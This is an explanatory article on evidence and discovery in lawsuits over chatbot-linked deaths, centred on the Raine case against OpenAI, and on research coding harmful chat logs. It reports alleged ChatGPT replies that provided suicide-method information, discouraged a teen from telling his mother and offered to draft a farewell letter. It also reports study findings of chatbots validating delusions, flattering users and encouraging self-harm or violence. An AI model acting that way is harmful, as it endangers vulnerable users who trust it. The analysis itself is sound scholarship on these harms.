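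Corley also denied the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. In her view, a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a struggling minor. A family that sues may find that the passages it most wants to keep private are also the most important to its claim.

Other rulings also favored public access but carry less weight. In July 2025, Wang refused to seal parts of filings about the demand that OpenAI preserve data, despite the company's claim that they contained sensitive technical details, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025). In April 2025, a Georgia judge unsealed records in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case, finding no privacy harm that clearly outweighed the public interest. The *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) also notes that neither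 party opposed the request, so the judge did not have to resolve a dispute over it.

### What families have to hand over

For bereaved relatives, the company's discovery requests can be the hardest part of a suit. To learn what else was happening in the user's life, the company can ask for the user's phone, text messages, school and medical records, and conversations with other chatbots. Therapy records normally have strong legal protection, but a plaintiff who makes the user's mental state part of the case may lose some of that protection.

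Documents obtained by the Financial Times show that OpenAI, in *Raine*, requested a full list of the people who attended the memorial service. It also sought "any videos or photographs taken, or eulogies given", according to Storyboard18. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. Above the Law (2025), an often sarcastic legal news site, asked whether OpenAI wanted to convince people "not even to bother to sue".

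A defense lawyer might have a less sinister reason to want some names. People who came to the service may have known Adam well and could testify about his state of mind before he died. Eulogies may also describe his relationship with his parents, which affects what they can recover, because wrongful death damages in California include the loss of love and companionship. But this does not explain very well why the company needs photographs of mourners or a list of everyone who came, when it could ask the parents who was close to their son.

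OpenAI's request is not a court order, so the family can object that it is too broad or that it invades the guests' privacy, which the California constitution protects even in disputes between private parties. OpenAI would then have to ask the judge to compel an answer, and the judge could limit the request to, for example, the friends who spoke with Adam in his last months.

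## When a transcript can be shown to a jury

Before either side can show a chat transcript to a jury, the judge must rule on any objections from the other side. The judge often does this before the trial starts, and may admit some messages and exclude others. No court has yet made these rulings for a chatbot transcript in a death case, so lawyers have to argue from rules written with letters, phone calls and machine readouts in mind.

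The Federal Rules of Evidence will govern *Lyons* and *Gavalas*, and the California Evidence Code will govern the coordinated ChatGPT cases. The two sets of rules are similar on most points.

| Objection | Federal rule | California section |
|---|---|---|
| The record may not be genuine | 901; 902(13) and (14) for certified electronic records | 1400 and 1401; 1552 for printouts |
| The words are hearsay | 801 to 803 | 1200; 1220 to 1227 and 1250 for the main exceptions |
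| The excerpt lacks context | 106 | 356 |
| The material is unfairly prejudicial | 403 | 352 |

### Showing that the record is genuine

Under Rule 901(a), a party needs enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that an item is what the party claims it is. Section 1400 sets nearly the same test, and section 1401 requires a party to meet it before using a writing or other evidence of its contents. The test is easy to meet because the judge does not have to believe the chat is genuine. A father could probably meet it by testifying that he unlocked his son's phone, opened the app and photographed the screen. The company could still try to persuade the jury that the photograph is fake.

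The father's testimony shows what was on the phone, but not who typed the messages. A login identifies only an account, and a brother or friend may know the password. To identify the writer, courts often rely on details that few other people would know, and long, confiding conversations are full of them. A short exchange on a shared laptop is harder to attribute.

Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing, instead of testifying live, that server logs came from a system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows the same kind of certification for data copied from a device, usually using a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters even one character of the file, the hash changes. An examiner can record the hash when copying a phone, and the other side can recalculate it before trial. If the two match, nobody has changed the copy since the examiner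 made it, although somebody could have edited the data on the phone before then.

California has no close equivalent of these two rules. Under section 1552, a court presumes that a printout accurately represents the data in a computer until the other side offers evidence that it doesn't, but the presumption doesn't cover whether the data itself is true or complete. Under section 1414, a party can also authenticate a writing by showing that its opponent has admitted it is genuine or acted as if it were. OpenAI filed chat transcripts with its answer in *Raine*, so it would struggle to dispute that those transcripts are genuine.

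An "accurate result" can mean a faithful record or a true statement. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses a complaint that the rule on authenticating a system's output confuses authenticity with reliability. A server that stores chats is accurate if it reproduces what appeared on the user's screen, even if the chatbot's replies were false. A certificate can likewise prove that the software gave a message a high moderation score, but not that the user was in danger.

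### Testing for alteration

A chat screenshot is easy to fake. Anyone can use a web browser's built-in tools to retype the words on a page before capturing it. Someone can also tell a chatbot to repeat a sentence and then crop out the instruction, which leaves a genuine but misleading image. Comparing the screenshot with the server log should expose both tricks, so authenticity will probably cause less trouble in these suits than in disputes where the parties have only pictures. Authenticity is harder to establish if the phone shows a message that the log lacks. An examiner would then look for other traces, such as an earlier export or a copy the app saved on the phone.

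Federal rulemakers have considered a special procedure for evidence alleged to be an AI fake. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a working draft of a new Rule 901(c). The party challenging an item would first need enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated it. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee saw no need to adopt the rule yet, partly because judges have seen so few of these disputes. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced one.

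*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, a commentary on the committee's work (Brinsa, 2026), reports that the survey asked about photographs, video and audio, so its results are weak evidence of how often people fake chats. The draft rule does cover text, but it would not apply to a message someone retyped by hand, because that does not involve generative AI. Brinsa also lists the warning signs that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, proposed adding to the official note, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. These signs are especially useful for a transcript, because plain text has no shadows or lip movements to examine.

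A lawyer who wants to tell jurors that chats are easy to forge has to connect that claim to the case. Furman cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how to fake a text message because the defense had not made that connection. A company that wants to suggest that a parent edited a chat would need some evidence that this parent did so.

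### The user's words

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker in front of the jury, and nobody can cross-examine a user who has died.

The most useful hearsay exception for families covers a person's state of mind at the time of speaking (Rule 803(3) and section 1250). Under this exception, "I feel hopeless tonight" can be used to prove how the user felt that night, but "My doctor told me I was getting better" can't be used to prove what the doctor said. In California, the judge must also exclude such a statement if the circumstances suggest that it is untrustworthy. A company could argue that role-play messages, which are common on companion chatbots, are untrustworthy.

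Other messages need no hearsay exception, because nobody offers them to prove that what they say is true. Soelberg's estate and his mother's estate would both use his messages about her spying on him to show that he believed it, and both argue that the belief was false. A user's message claiming to be 15 can show that the chatbot had received that information, whatever the user's real age.

The company can use the user's words more freely. A party's own statements are admissible against that party, even to prove that they are true, so Allan Brooks and Hannah Madden can expect OpenAI to quote their messages. In a California wrongful death case, section 1227 lets the defendant use the dead user's statements against the relatives who are suing. Since December 2024, the federal rule has had a similar effect when a party's claim derives directly from the speaker's, as an estate's does in a survival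 action. Whether the federal rule also covers the relatives' own wrongful death claim may depend on how state law defines that claim.

If a user wrote, "I have felt like this since I was eleven," the company could offer that sentence under Section 1227 to prove that the user's despair began years before the first chat. Section 1227 would not help OpenAI in the same way in the suit by Suzanne Adams's estate, because that suit is over Adams's death and the messages are her son's.

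### The chatbot's words

Plaintiffs have three ways to answer a hearsay objection to the chatbot's replies. One is to argue that the replies are not hearsay, because Rule 801 defines a statement as something a *person* asserts. Furman accepts that the hearsay rule is "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), California's Supreme Court similarly held that the photographs and data from an automated red-light camera were not hearsay.

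The comparison with a camera is the weak point because a chatbot produces sentences rather than recording light, and people at the company write some of the instructions behind those sentences. Sometimes staff write the sentences too. A fixed crisis message that an employee drafted is a person's statement, even though software determines when the app displays it.

The law may also change. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin wants to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. His proposal would still admit some AI statements, and it is aimed at witnesses who want the jury to believe the chatbot, while families in these cases mostly want the jury to see that the chatbot was wrong.

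Plaintiffs therefore do better to offer a chatbot's reply for its effect on the reader, an argument that would work even if Bellin's proposal became law. If a chatbot told a man that his relatives were plotting against him, the reply matters because he read it, and the plaintiffs don't claim that it was true. His next message will often show that he read it, but the last reply in a conversation may have no message after it.

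The argument also fails if the plaintiffs need the reply to be true. Suppose a user asks a chatbot why it keeps asking questions, and it answers that its makers built it to keep people talking. That answer is good evidence of what the user read, but poor evidence of what the makers intended, because chatbots can give plausible but false accounts of their own design. A judge could admit the reply for the first purpose and tell jurors to ignore it for the second, though jurors may struggle to do that.

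Plaintiffs could argue that the reply is the company's own admission, which would let them use it for both purposes. The federal rule covers statements by a party's agent or employee on a matter within the scope of the job. California's section 1222 is narrower and requires authority to speak for the party. But agency law concerns people and organizations, and software can't agree to act for anyone. Plaintiffs might instead compare the chatbot to a printed manual, which is clearly a statement by the company. However, someone at the company approved the manual, while probably nobody there saw the reply before the user did.

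The argument that a reply is the company's admission conflicts with the first argument, that it is nobody's statement. Lawyers may still plead the two as alternatives. A company has a similar problem if it calls the replies its own protected speech and then denies that they are its statements.

Human reviewers' notes in a server log are statements by people. Plaintiffs can offer an employee's note as the company's own statement, but for a contractor's note they may first have to prove that the contractor was acting as the company's agent. Complaints from other users, even inaccurate ones, can show that a company had heard about a problem. In litigation over social media, Los Angeles judge Carolyn Kuhl largely refused YouTube's request to exclude such complaints as hearsay, as Daily Journal's *Snap exits first teen trial while key rulings steer social media litigation* reports.

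### Adding the context of an excerpt

When one side shows the jury part of a conversation, the other side can usually add any other parts needed to understand it. If a family's lawyer displays the reply "You don't owe them an explanation," the company could add the message before it, in which the user asked how to decline a wedding invitation.

When one party shows jurors part of a transcript, Federal Rule 106 lets the opposing party require that they see other material at the same time if fairness requires it, even if that material would otherwise be hearsay. California's section 356 lets the opposing party introduce the rest of the conversation on the same subject, along with other writings needed to understand the excerpt. The California wording may suit transcripts better because Rule 106 applies to a "statement". If a plaintiff has argued that a chatbot can't make statements, the same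 argument may be used to keep out the chatbot's other replies. A federal judge could probably avoid that result by using the general power to control how parties present evidence.

Neither rule automatically admits months of chats. If a chatbot recommended a crisis line in March, the company will want jurors to know that when they read a harmful reply from June. The family could respond that the March message does not explain the June one. The company may be able to present the March message later as part of its own case, so much of the dispute will be about timing. Jurors may form a view of a shocking excerpt long before the defense begins. In *Raine*, the parties already disagree about whether the complaint quotes the chats fairly.

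Federal Rule 1006 lets a party summarize records that are too long to examine conveniently in court, such as hundreds of hours of conversation, provided that the other side can inspect the originals. California has a similar provision. The father in *Habib* could present his word count to a jury this way, and the company could respond with counts of its own.

### Unfair prejudice and the social media trials

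A judge can exclude even genuine and relevant messages if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs their value as evidence. Most good evidence hurts one side, so harm alone does not make it unfair. A reply that encouraged a user to hide his distress from his parents would damage the company by helping to prove the family's claim. A user's racist joke or sexual fantasy could be unfairly prejudicial because it might lead jurors to dislike him without helping them understand the chatbot's behavior. The judge can order a redaction or a neutral description instead of excluding the whole exchange.

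The best guide so far to how a California judge might do this comes from the trials in Los Angeles over whether social media harmed teenagers. These are bellwether trials, test cases that help the parties judge what similar claims are worth. Judge Kuhl made several rulings before the first one:

- She allowed evidence about bullying by other children, the platforms' internal usage data, and the opinions that doctors had formed about causes while treating the plaintiffs. She kept out graphic sexual details about one minor and told the lawyers to describe the bullying in general terms, as MLex's *Calif. judge draws evidentiary lines ahead of bellwether social-media trial* (2026) reports.
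- She excluded most references to alleged drug use by the plaintiff known as K.G.M. Daily Journal reports that she found the companies' evidence speculative and saw a "serious risk of prejudice".
- She barred the companies from using the families' past lawsuits to suggest that they were suing for money.

During the trial, Kuhl also stopped Meta from introducing a housing application in which K.G.M. had reported childhood abuse, according to Fox Business' *Judge blocks Meta from introducing 'exaggerated' claims in social media trial*. K.G.M. won $6 million from Meta and Google, and the companies failed to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports.

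The same kind of dispute returned in September 2026, before the next trials, when the companies and the teenagers argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Violence at home can cause depression, so a jury that never hears of it may blame an app for too much of the harm. But jurors who do hear of it may turn against the parents, or decide that the teenager was beyond help, even if the app made things worse. Meta settled with the plaintiff in the second trial during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

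Kuhl's rulings don't bind Judge Schulman, and a chatbot death case differs in ways that may help the company. A wrongful death claim puts the parents' relationship with the child at issue, so evidence about the home matters more than it did in K.G.M.'s case. The transcript may also contain that evidence. If a teenager told ChatGPT that his father had hit him, section 1227 removes the hearsay objection when the company offers that message in a wrongful death suit. The family's best remaining objection would be unfair prejudice, but the message is hard to leave out if the chatbot's reply to it is part of the family's case.

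Before the second trial, Kuhl refused to exclude newly produced data from user accounts but barred parts of a late expert report on it. Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial* reports that she found the extra analysis too late for the plaintiff to answer fairly. A family that receives a server log shortly before trial may therefore not be able to have its expert add a new theory based on it.

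### Proposed Rule 707

Another federal proposal, Rule 707, concerns whether AI output is reliable. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid that test by offering a computer's conclusion without an expert. The first draft of Rule 707, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" whenever the same conclusion from a human witness would have to meet them.

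The Advisory Committee voted 8-1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. One witness had searched for cases in which someone offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none as of January 2026 (U.S. Courts, *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet*, 2026). Other commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

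In May 2026 the committee revised the text of the rule but took no action on it. Furman reports that the new version refers to "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. By the fall, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

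Even if the rule took effect, it probably would not apply to a chat that a family offers as the cause of harm. The family would use the chat to prove what the chatbot wrote, and a human witness needs no expertise to report what someone wrote. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth suggested limiting the rule to "computer-generated conclusions", which would make this clearer. Applying the rule to such a chat would be odd, because a company could then exclude a dangerous reply by arguing that its own product is unreliable.

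The rule could apply to other parts of the server log, such as moderation scores. A psychologist who testified that a message showed a high risk of suicide would be giving an expert opinion, so a party that used a moderation score to prove the same thing would have to show that the score is reliable. Plaintiffs who used the score only to show that the company's system had flagged the message would not need to show this, because they would not be asking the jury to trust the score. The rule could also apply if a party used an AI model to classify thousands of messages as sycophantic or ordinary and offered the totals without an expert witness.

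Rule 707 would apply only in federal court, so it would not cover most of the ChatGPT death cases. Legal Theory Blog notes that the states have not agreed on a common approach, which leaves Judge Schulman to apply the existing Evidence Code.

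## How each side reads the same conversation

Even when both sides accept that a transcript is genuine, they can draw opposite conclusions from it. In *Raine*, the clearest example so far, Adam Raine's parents stress how often ChatGPT mentioned suicide to their son, and OpenAI stresses how often the chatbot told him to get help. Both counts come from the same chats. No court has checked either count, and the public can't because the full transcripts are under seal.

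### The family's account

Edelson PC, the family's law firm, sets out its version in the *First Amended Complaint*, which covers about seven months, from September 2024 until Adam's death on April 11, 2025. At first he asked mostly about schoolwork and universities, and in October he asked about California's rules for young drivers. Late in the fall he wrote that he felt lonely and numb. In December he told ChatGPT that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. According to the lawyers, he reported four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, advised him against confiding in his mother and, in his last days, offered to help him write a farewell letter.

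The lawyers also allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and that by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. By their count, 67% of his conversations included mental health themes, and he mentioned suicide 213 times while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

They add that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If "a few dozen" chats means about 30, Adam's total use also increased tenfold, so self-harm may have taken up much the same share of his messages in April as in January. Even so, he was writing about it far more often, which gave ChatGPT far more chances to respond well or badly.

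The complaint acknowledges that ChatGPT suggested help. Edelson PC writes that ChatGPT answered several explicitly suicidal messages with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" and then continued the conversation. A New York Times report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes Adam's father finding help-line messages "again and again" in the chats. The parties therefore agree that ChatGPT referred Adam to help, but they disagree about how much those referrals count given everything else it wrote.

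### OpenAI's "full reading"

OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. Carrier Management (2025) quotes OpenAI's claim that a "full reading" of the chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, though that question depends on much more than the chats. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT in his last days and weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people.

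In a public statement, OpenAI said the original complaint used "selective portions" of Adam's chats "that require more context". One of the family's lawyers, J. Eli Wade-Scott, told PolitiFact that the company was disingenuous to shift liability, and that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said".

The amended complaint already contains some of the evidence OpenAI relies on. It quotes a message from Adam's last days in which he wrote that he had been "suicidal since I was like 11". OpenAI can fairly use this message to show that his despair began before ChatGPT. The plaintiffs' lawyers, also fairly, quote it mainly because ChatGPT replied that he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to help with the letter.

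OpenAI's objection to selective quotation also has some basis. In one exchange, the lawyers reproduce Adam's question and ChatGPT's eventual harmful answer but replace the reply in between with a bracketed note that ChatGPT resisted and provided crisis resources. The introduction to the complaint also cuts off a sentence from one of ChatGPT's last technical answers and presents it as complete. The longer version, many pages later, continues "but only under the right conditions". The missing words do not make the answer safe, and a reader might even find the longer version worse. But cutting a sentence short gives the other side an easy way to attack the whole selection, especially since the completeness rules usually let the jury hear the rest.

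OpenAI also reads the conversation selectively. A company can submit every message to the court and still base its public case on the hundred that make it look best.

### How both sets of numbers can be true

The family's count and OpenAI's count probably overlap. A reply that names a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so it can be both one of the family's 1,275 mentions and one of OpenAI's 100 referrals. If each of the 100 referrals used the word twice, they would account for 200 mentions and leave 1,075. Readers cannot tell from the total alone how many of those were warnings, sympathetic questions or dangerous advice.

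The six-to-one ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT tends to write much longer messages than its users do. If it wrote six times as many words as Adam, both mentioned suicide at the same rate per word. Adam's 213 mentions may also understate how often he disclosed that he was in danger, because a search for the word "suicide" misses messages like "I'm going to do it", which the complaint quotes.

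OpenAI's figure doesn't show what else each reply contained. The family alleges that ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam crisis resources along with the information he wanted about methods. If so, OpenAI could count a reply as a referral while the family counts the same reply as a failure. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a test with simulated users, found a similar mix in a reply from xAI's Grok, which gave a simulated teenage girl two crisis lines and also validated her suicidal thoughts.

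The figure also leaves out what happened after each referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply. The least persistent chatbot stopped suggesting help almost as soon as the user refused, while the most persistent continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. Chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

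"More than 100 referrals" could therefore describe a chatbot that kept urging Adam to get help or one that dropped the subject after each referral. Even the most persistent chatbot in the study asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. Across all the chatbots, only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues used scripted users and models available in September 2026, so their results can't show how GPT-4o responded to Adam, but they do show that a jury would need to see the order of the messages.

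*Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* (The Free Press Journal) reports that The Washington Post found 74 warnings against suicide in Adam's account data, which the family's lawyers had shared. OpenAI's figure is much higher, but the two may not conflict. A suggestion that Adam talk to a relative would count as directing him to a trusted person, but perhaps not as a warning against suicide. The counts may also cover different periods. Silberling (2025), in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, reports that OpenAI's count covers roughly nine months, while the complaint describes regular use over seven.

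These counts leave out the most useful number, which is how many times Adam wrote something that called for a referral. More than 100 referrals would mean that ChatGPT rarely missed one if he did so 110 times, but it may have missed most of them if he did so 400 times. To get that number, someone has to read Adam's messages as well as ChatGPT's and decide which of his called for a referral.

### From quotations to timelines

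The simplest way to present a transcript is to quote from it. A quotation can prove that the chatbot wrote something at least once, which may be enough if the reply was dangerous in itself. It can't show whether the reply was typical. Counting helps show that, but the result depends on what the reader counts.

Ben, an invented user, has a cough that won't go away. He discusses it with a chatbot in ten conversations over a month. In some replies the chatbot urges him to see a doctor, and in others it says he can wait.

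| Conversation | Replies urging a doctor | Replies saying he can wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 0 |
| Second to fifth | 8 (2 in each) | 4 (1 in each) |
| Sixth to ninth | 4 (1 in each) | 8 (2 in each) |
| Tenth, on the last day | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 15 |

Ben's transcripts support three accurate summaries. A lawyer for the company would count messages and argue that the chatbot mostly gave Ben good advice, because it urged him to see a doctor in 42 of 57 replies, or 74%. Counting conversations gives an even split, because "see a doctor" was the more common advice in five of them and "you can wait" in the other five. Ben's lawyer would focus on the last day, when every reply told him to wait.

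The message count depends heavily on one long conversation at the start. Without it, the totals are 12 replies urging Ben to see a doctor and 15 saying he can wait. Counting conversations avoids that problem but gives a brief exchange as much weight as a long one. The last day's replies matter if Ben acted on them, but they are weak evidence of how the chatbot behaved over the month.

A timeline would show that the advice got steadily worse, which all three approaches miss. The family in *Raine* similarly describes ChatGPT changing from a homework helper into a confidant. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published more than a year after Adam's death, describes updates meant to detect risk that emerges over time, which supports reading messages in sequence.

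The complaint gives two dates for the exchange about the farewell letter. The introduction places it five days before Adam's death, and the detailed account places it in the early hours of April 10, the day before he died. The times in the server log should settle which is correct. The difference could matter to both sides because five days would have left more time for other events to intervene.

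Even a good timeline of a chatbot's replies can show that they changed without showing why. Ben's chatbot may have started responding less carefully, or Ben may have started telling it that he felt better. The replies would look the same in both cases, so a fair timeline has to include the user's messages too.

### Coding by people and by models

Lawyers who want more than a keyword search can have trained readers code the transcript, which means labeling messages according to written definitions. One label might be "discourages the user from telling someone". The definitions should cover difficult cases in advance. Readers should work separately, without knowing which side benefits from a label, and someone should then check how often they agree.

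Simple percentages of agreement can mislead when most messages are harmless. Suppose two readers each label 10 of 100 replies harmful, and they agree on 90 of the 100. That sounds good, but they agree on only five of the harmful ones. Two readers who labeled replies at random in the same proportions would agree 82% of the time, because (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

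kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly call values between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate and those between 0.6 and 0.8 substantial. A high kappa shows that readers applied the definition consistently, but the definition itself could still be bad.

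People can't read hundreds of thousands of messages closely, so researchers increasingly code them with a language model and check a sample by hand. Nepal and colleagues did this with 41,450 replies. A team member coded 100 of them without seeing the model's labels and agreed with the model on 90.9% of judgments, with kappas from 0.68 to 0.88. Only one person checked the labels, so the study can't show whether a second person would have agreed with the first.

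Models also mislabel messages, which matters a great deal in a lawsuit. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026), two people checked every user message that a model had labeled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones. A lawyer who relied on the model would have wrongly told the jury that the other 51 messages were violent. Because the two people checked only labeled messages, their results don't show how many the model missed. The paper recommends using its labeling tool for broad statistics or to find messages for people to read, and lawyers would do well to follow that advice.

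### Comparing replies with the company's own rules

The parties can also compare each reply with the company's written rules for the chatbot, such as OpenAI's current Model Spec. The company chose these rules, so it can't easily dismiss them as unfair. The reader needs to know which rules were in force on the date of each reply.

Edelson PC describes three stages in OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, before Adam began using it regularly, OpenAI instructed it to give users who discussed suicide "a space" to feel heard, and not to end the conversation or encourage self-harm. On February 12, 2025, according to the complaint, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to "take extra care in risky situations".

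If a reply broke the rule in force at the time, the product did not do what its maker intended, but if it followed the rule, the family can argue that the rule was the problem. Several exchanges in *Raine* could support either argument. ChatGPT seems to have followed the 2024 instructions when it stayed in the conversation after Adam disclosed a suicide attempt, but it seems to have broken the part about not enabling self-harm when it gave him information about methods.

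The earliest rule is harder to apply than the complaint suggests. The guidelines defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts, and required ChatGPT to refuse requests for it. A teenager who writes that he feels hopeless isn't requesting that kind of content. The rule probably covered Adam's questions about methods, but it less clearly required ChatGPT to stop talking to him about his feelings.

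The family also points out that Adam's use rose sharply after the February change. The timing suggests a link, but his distress was growing over the same months, and ChatGPT was saving more memories about him. One user's record can't separate these influences. Comparing many users before and after the change would give much stronger evidence, but only OpenAI has the data to do it.

### Research on real chat logs

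In the most detailed study of harmful chat logs so far, Moore and colleagues collected chats from 19 users who reported psychological harm or whose families did, many of them through a support group. They began with 53 labels and reduced them to 28 after reading the logs and discussing disagreements. A model then scored how well each label fitted each message, from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. A label counted only if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the labels about harm and a few others.

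Members of the same group published two further studies. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined whether users or chatbots drove the delusions. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models would reply to excerpts from the logs. All three studies use the same or nearly the same logs, so they do not independently confirm one another.

| Study | Sample | Labels | Agreement |
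|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 19 users, 391,562 messages | 28, for users and chatbots | Kappa 0.613 among people, 0.566 between the model and the majority of people |
| Mehta and colleagues | 19 users, 390,447 messages | One: whether a message endorses a delusion | Kappa among people 0.60 for chatbot messages, 0.53 for user messages |
| *DelusionEval* | 589 excerpts from 18 users | 16, for chatbots | Kappa 0.566, from the first study, which used a different model to apply the labels |

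In the first study, 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. After messages expressing suicidal thoughts, they discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% (about seven cases). After violent messages, they encouraged violence in a third of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which looks like a mix-up with the discouragement figure.

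Conversations also tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot sent it. Plaintiffs may cite this as evidence that affectionate replies keep people talking. But users who are already absorbed may be more likely both to express affection and to stay, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The totals have the same weakness as Ben's message count. One user contributed 121,415 messages, 31% of the collection. The paper puts the share of chatbot messages showing sycophancy at more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. The difference may be because the lower figure comes from a chart that averages across users, which keeps the heaviest users from dominating it.

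Both sides in these lawsuits will ask whether the chatbot was leading the user or following. Mehta and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's later delusional messages, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted. The chatbot's messages did help, and a model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot.

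Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots. The effect of a user's delusional message on the chatbot halved in 0.46 turns, while a chatbot's effect on the user halved in 0.81 turns. The chatbot's effect on its own later replies had a half-life of 2.52 turns and was the largest of all when the researchers added up influence over time. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. A company that blames the user for introducing a false belief would still have to explain why its product kept repeating it.

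This evidence shows the order of messages and how well one predicts another, but it doesn't prove that one caused another. Something outside the chat, such as a week without sleep, could make a user's messages more delusional and also change what the chatbot was responding to. The researchers also note that their labels describe what a message contains, not what the user believed or whether the user was ill.

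*DelusionEval* provides evidence that long conversations can make replies worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, a chatbot's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages to its context. This fits the families' argument that safeguards weaken over time, and it is a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from a few messages in isolation.

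### Selected cases and base rates

The 19 users in these studies came forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The findings therefore describe what happens in harmful conversations but don't measure how common they are. The lawsuits involve the same kind of selection, since people rarely sue over conversations that went well.

Choosing excerpts adds another selection effect. *DelusionEval* used excerpts picked because they contained harmful replies. In the original excerpts, the average rate for four kinds of delusion-related behavior was 86.2%. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the rate was 50.3%. A drop was expected because the original replies had been chosen for being harmful. The comparison isn't exact, since GPT-4o wrote only about 64% of the originals, but a lawyer who picks the ten worst replies from a year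 of chats will create a similar gap. Those ten replies are still good evidence of what happened to the user, who did read them, but they are poor evidence of how often the product behaves that way.

Knowing how common suicidal conversations are among users in general (the base rate) can help put a transcript in perspective. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that this would be over 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. The company can point out that very few of those people die that week, so suicidal messages alone are a weak predictor of death. Families can respond that a company with so many users in danger should expect even rare failures to hurt many people.

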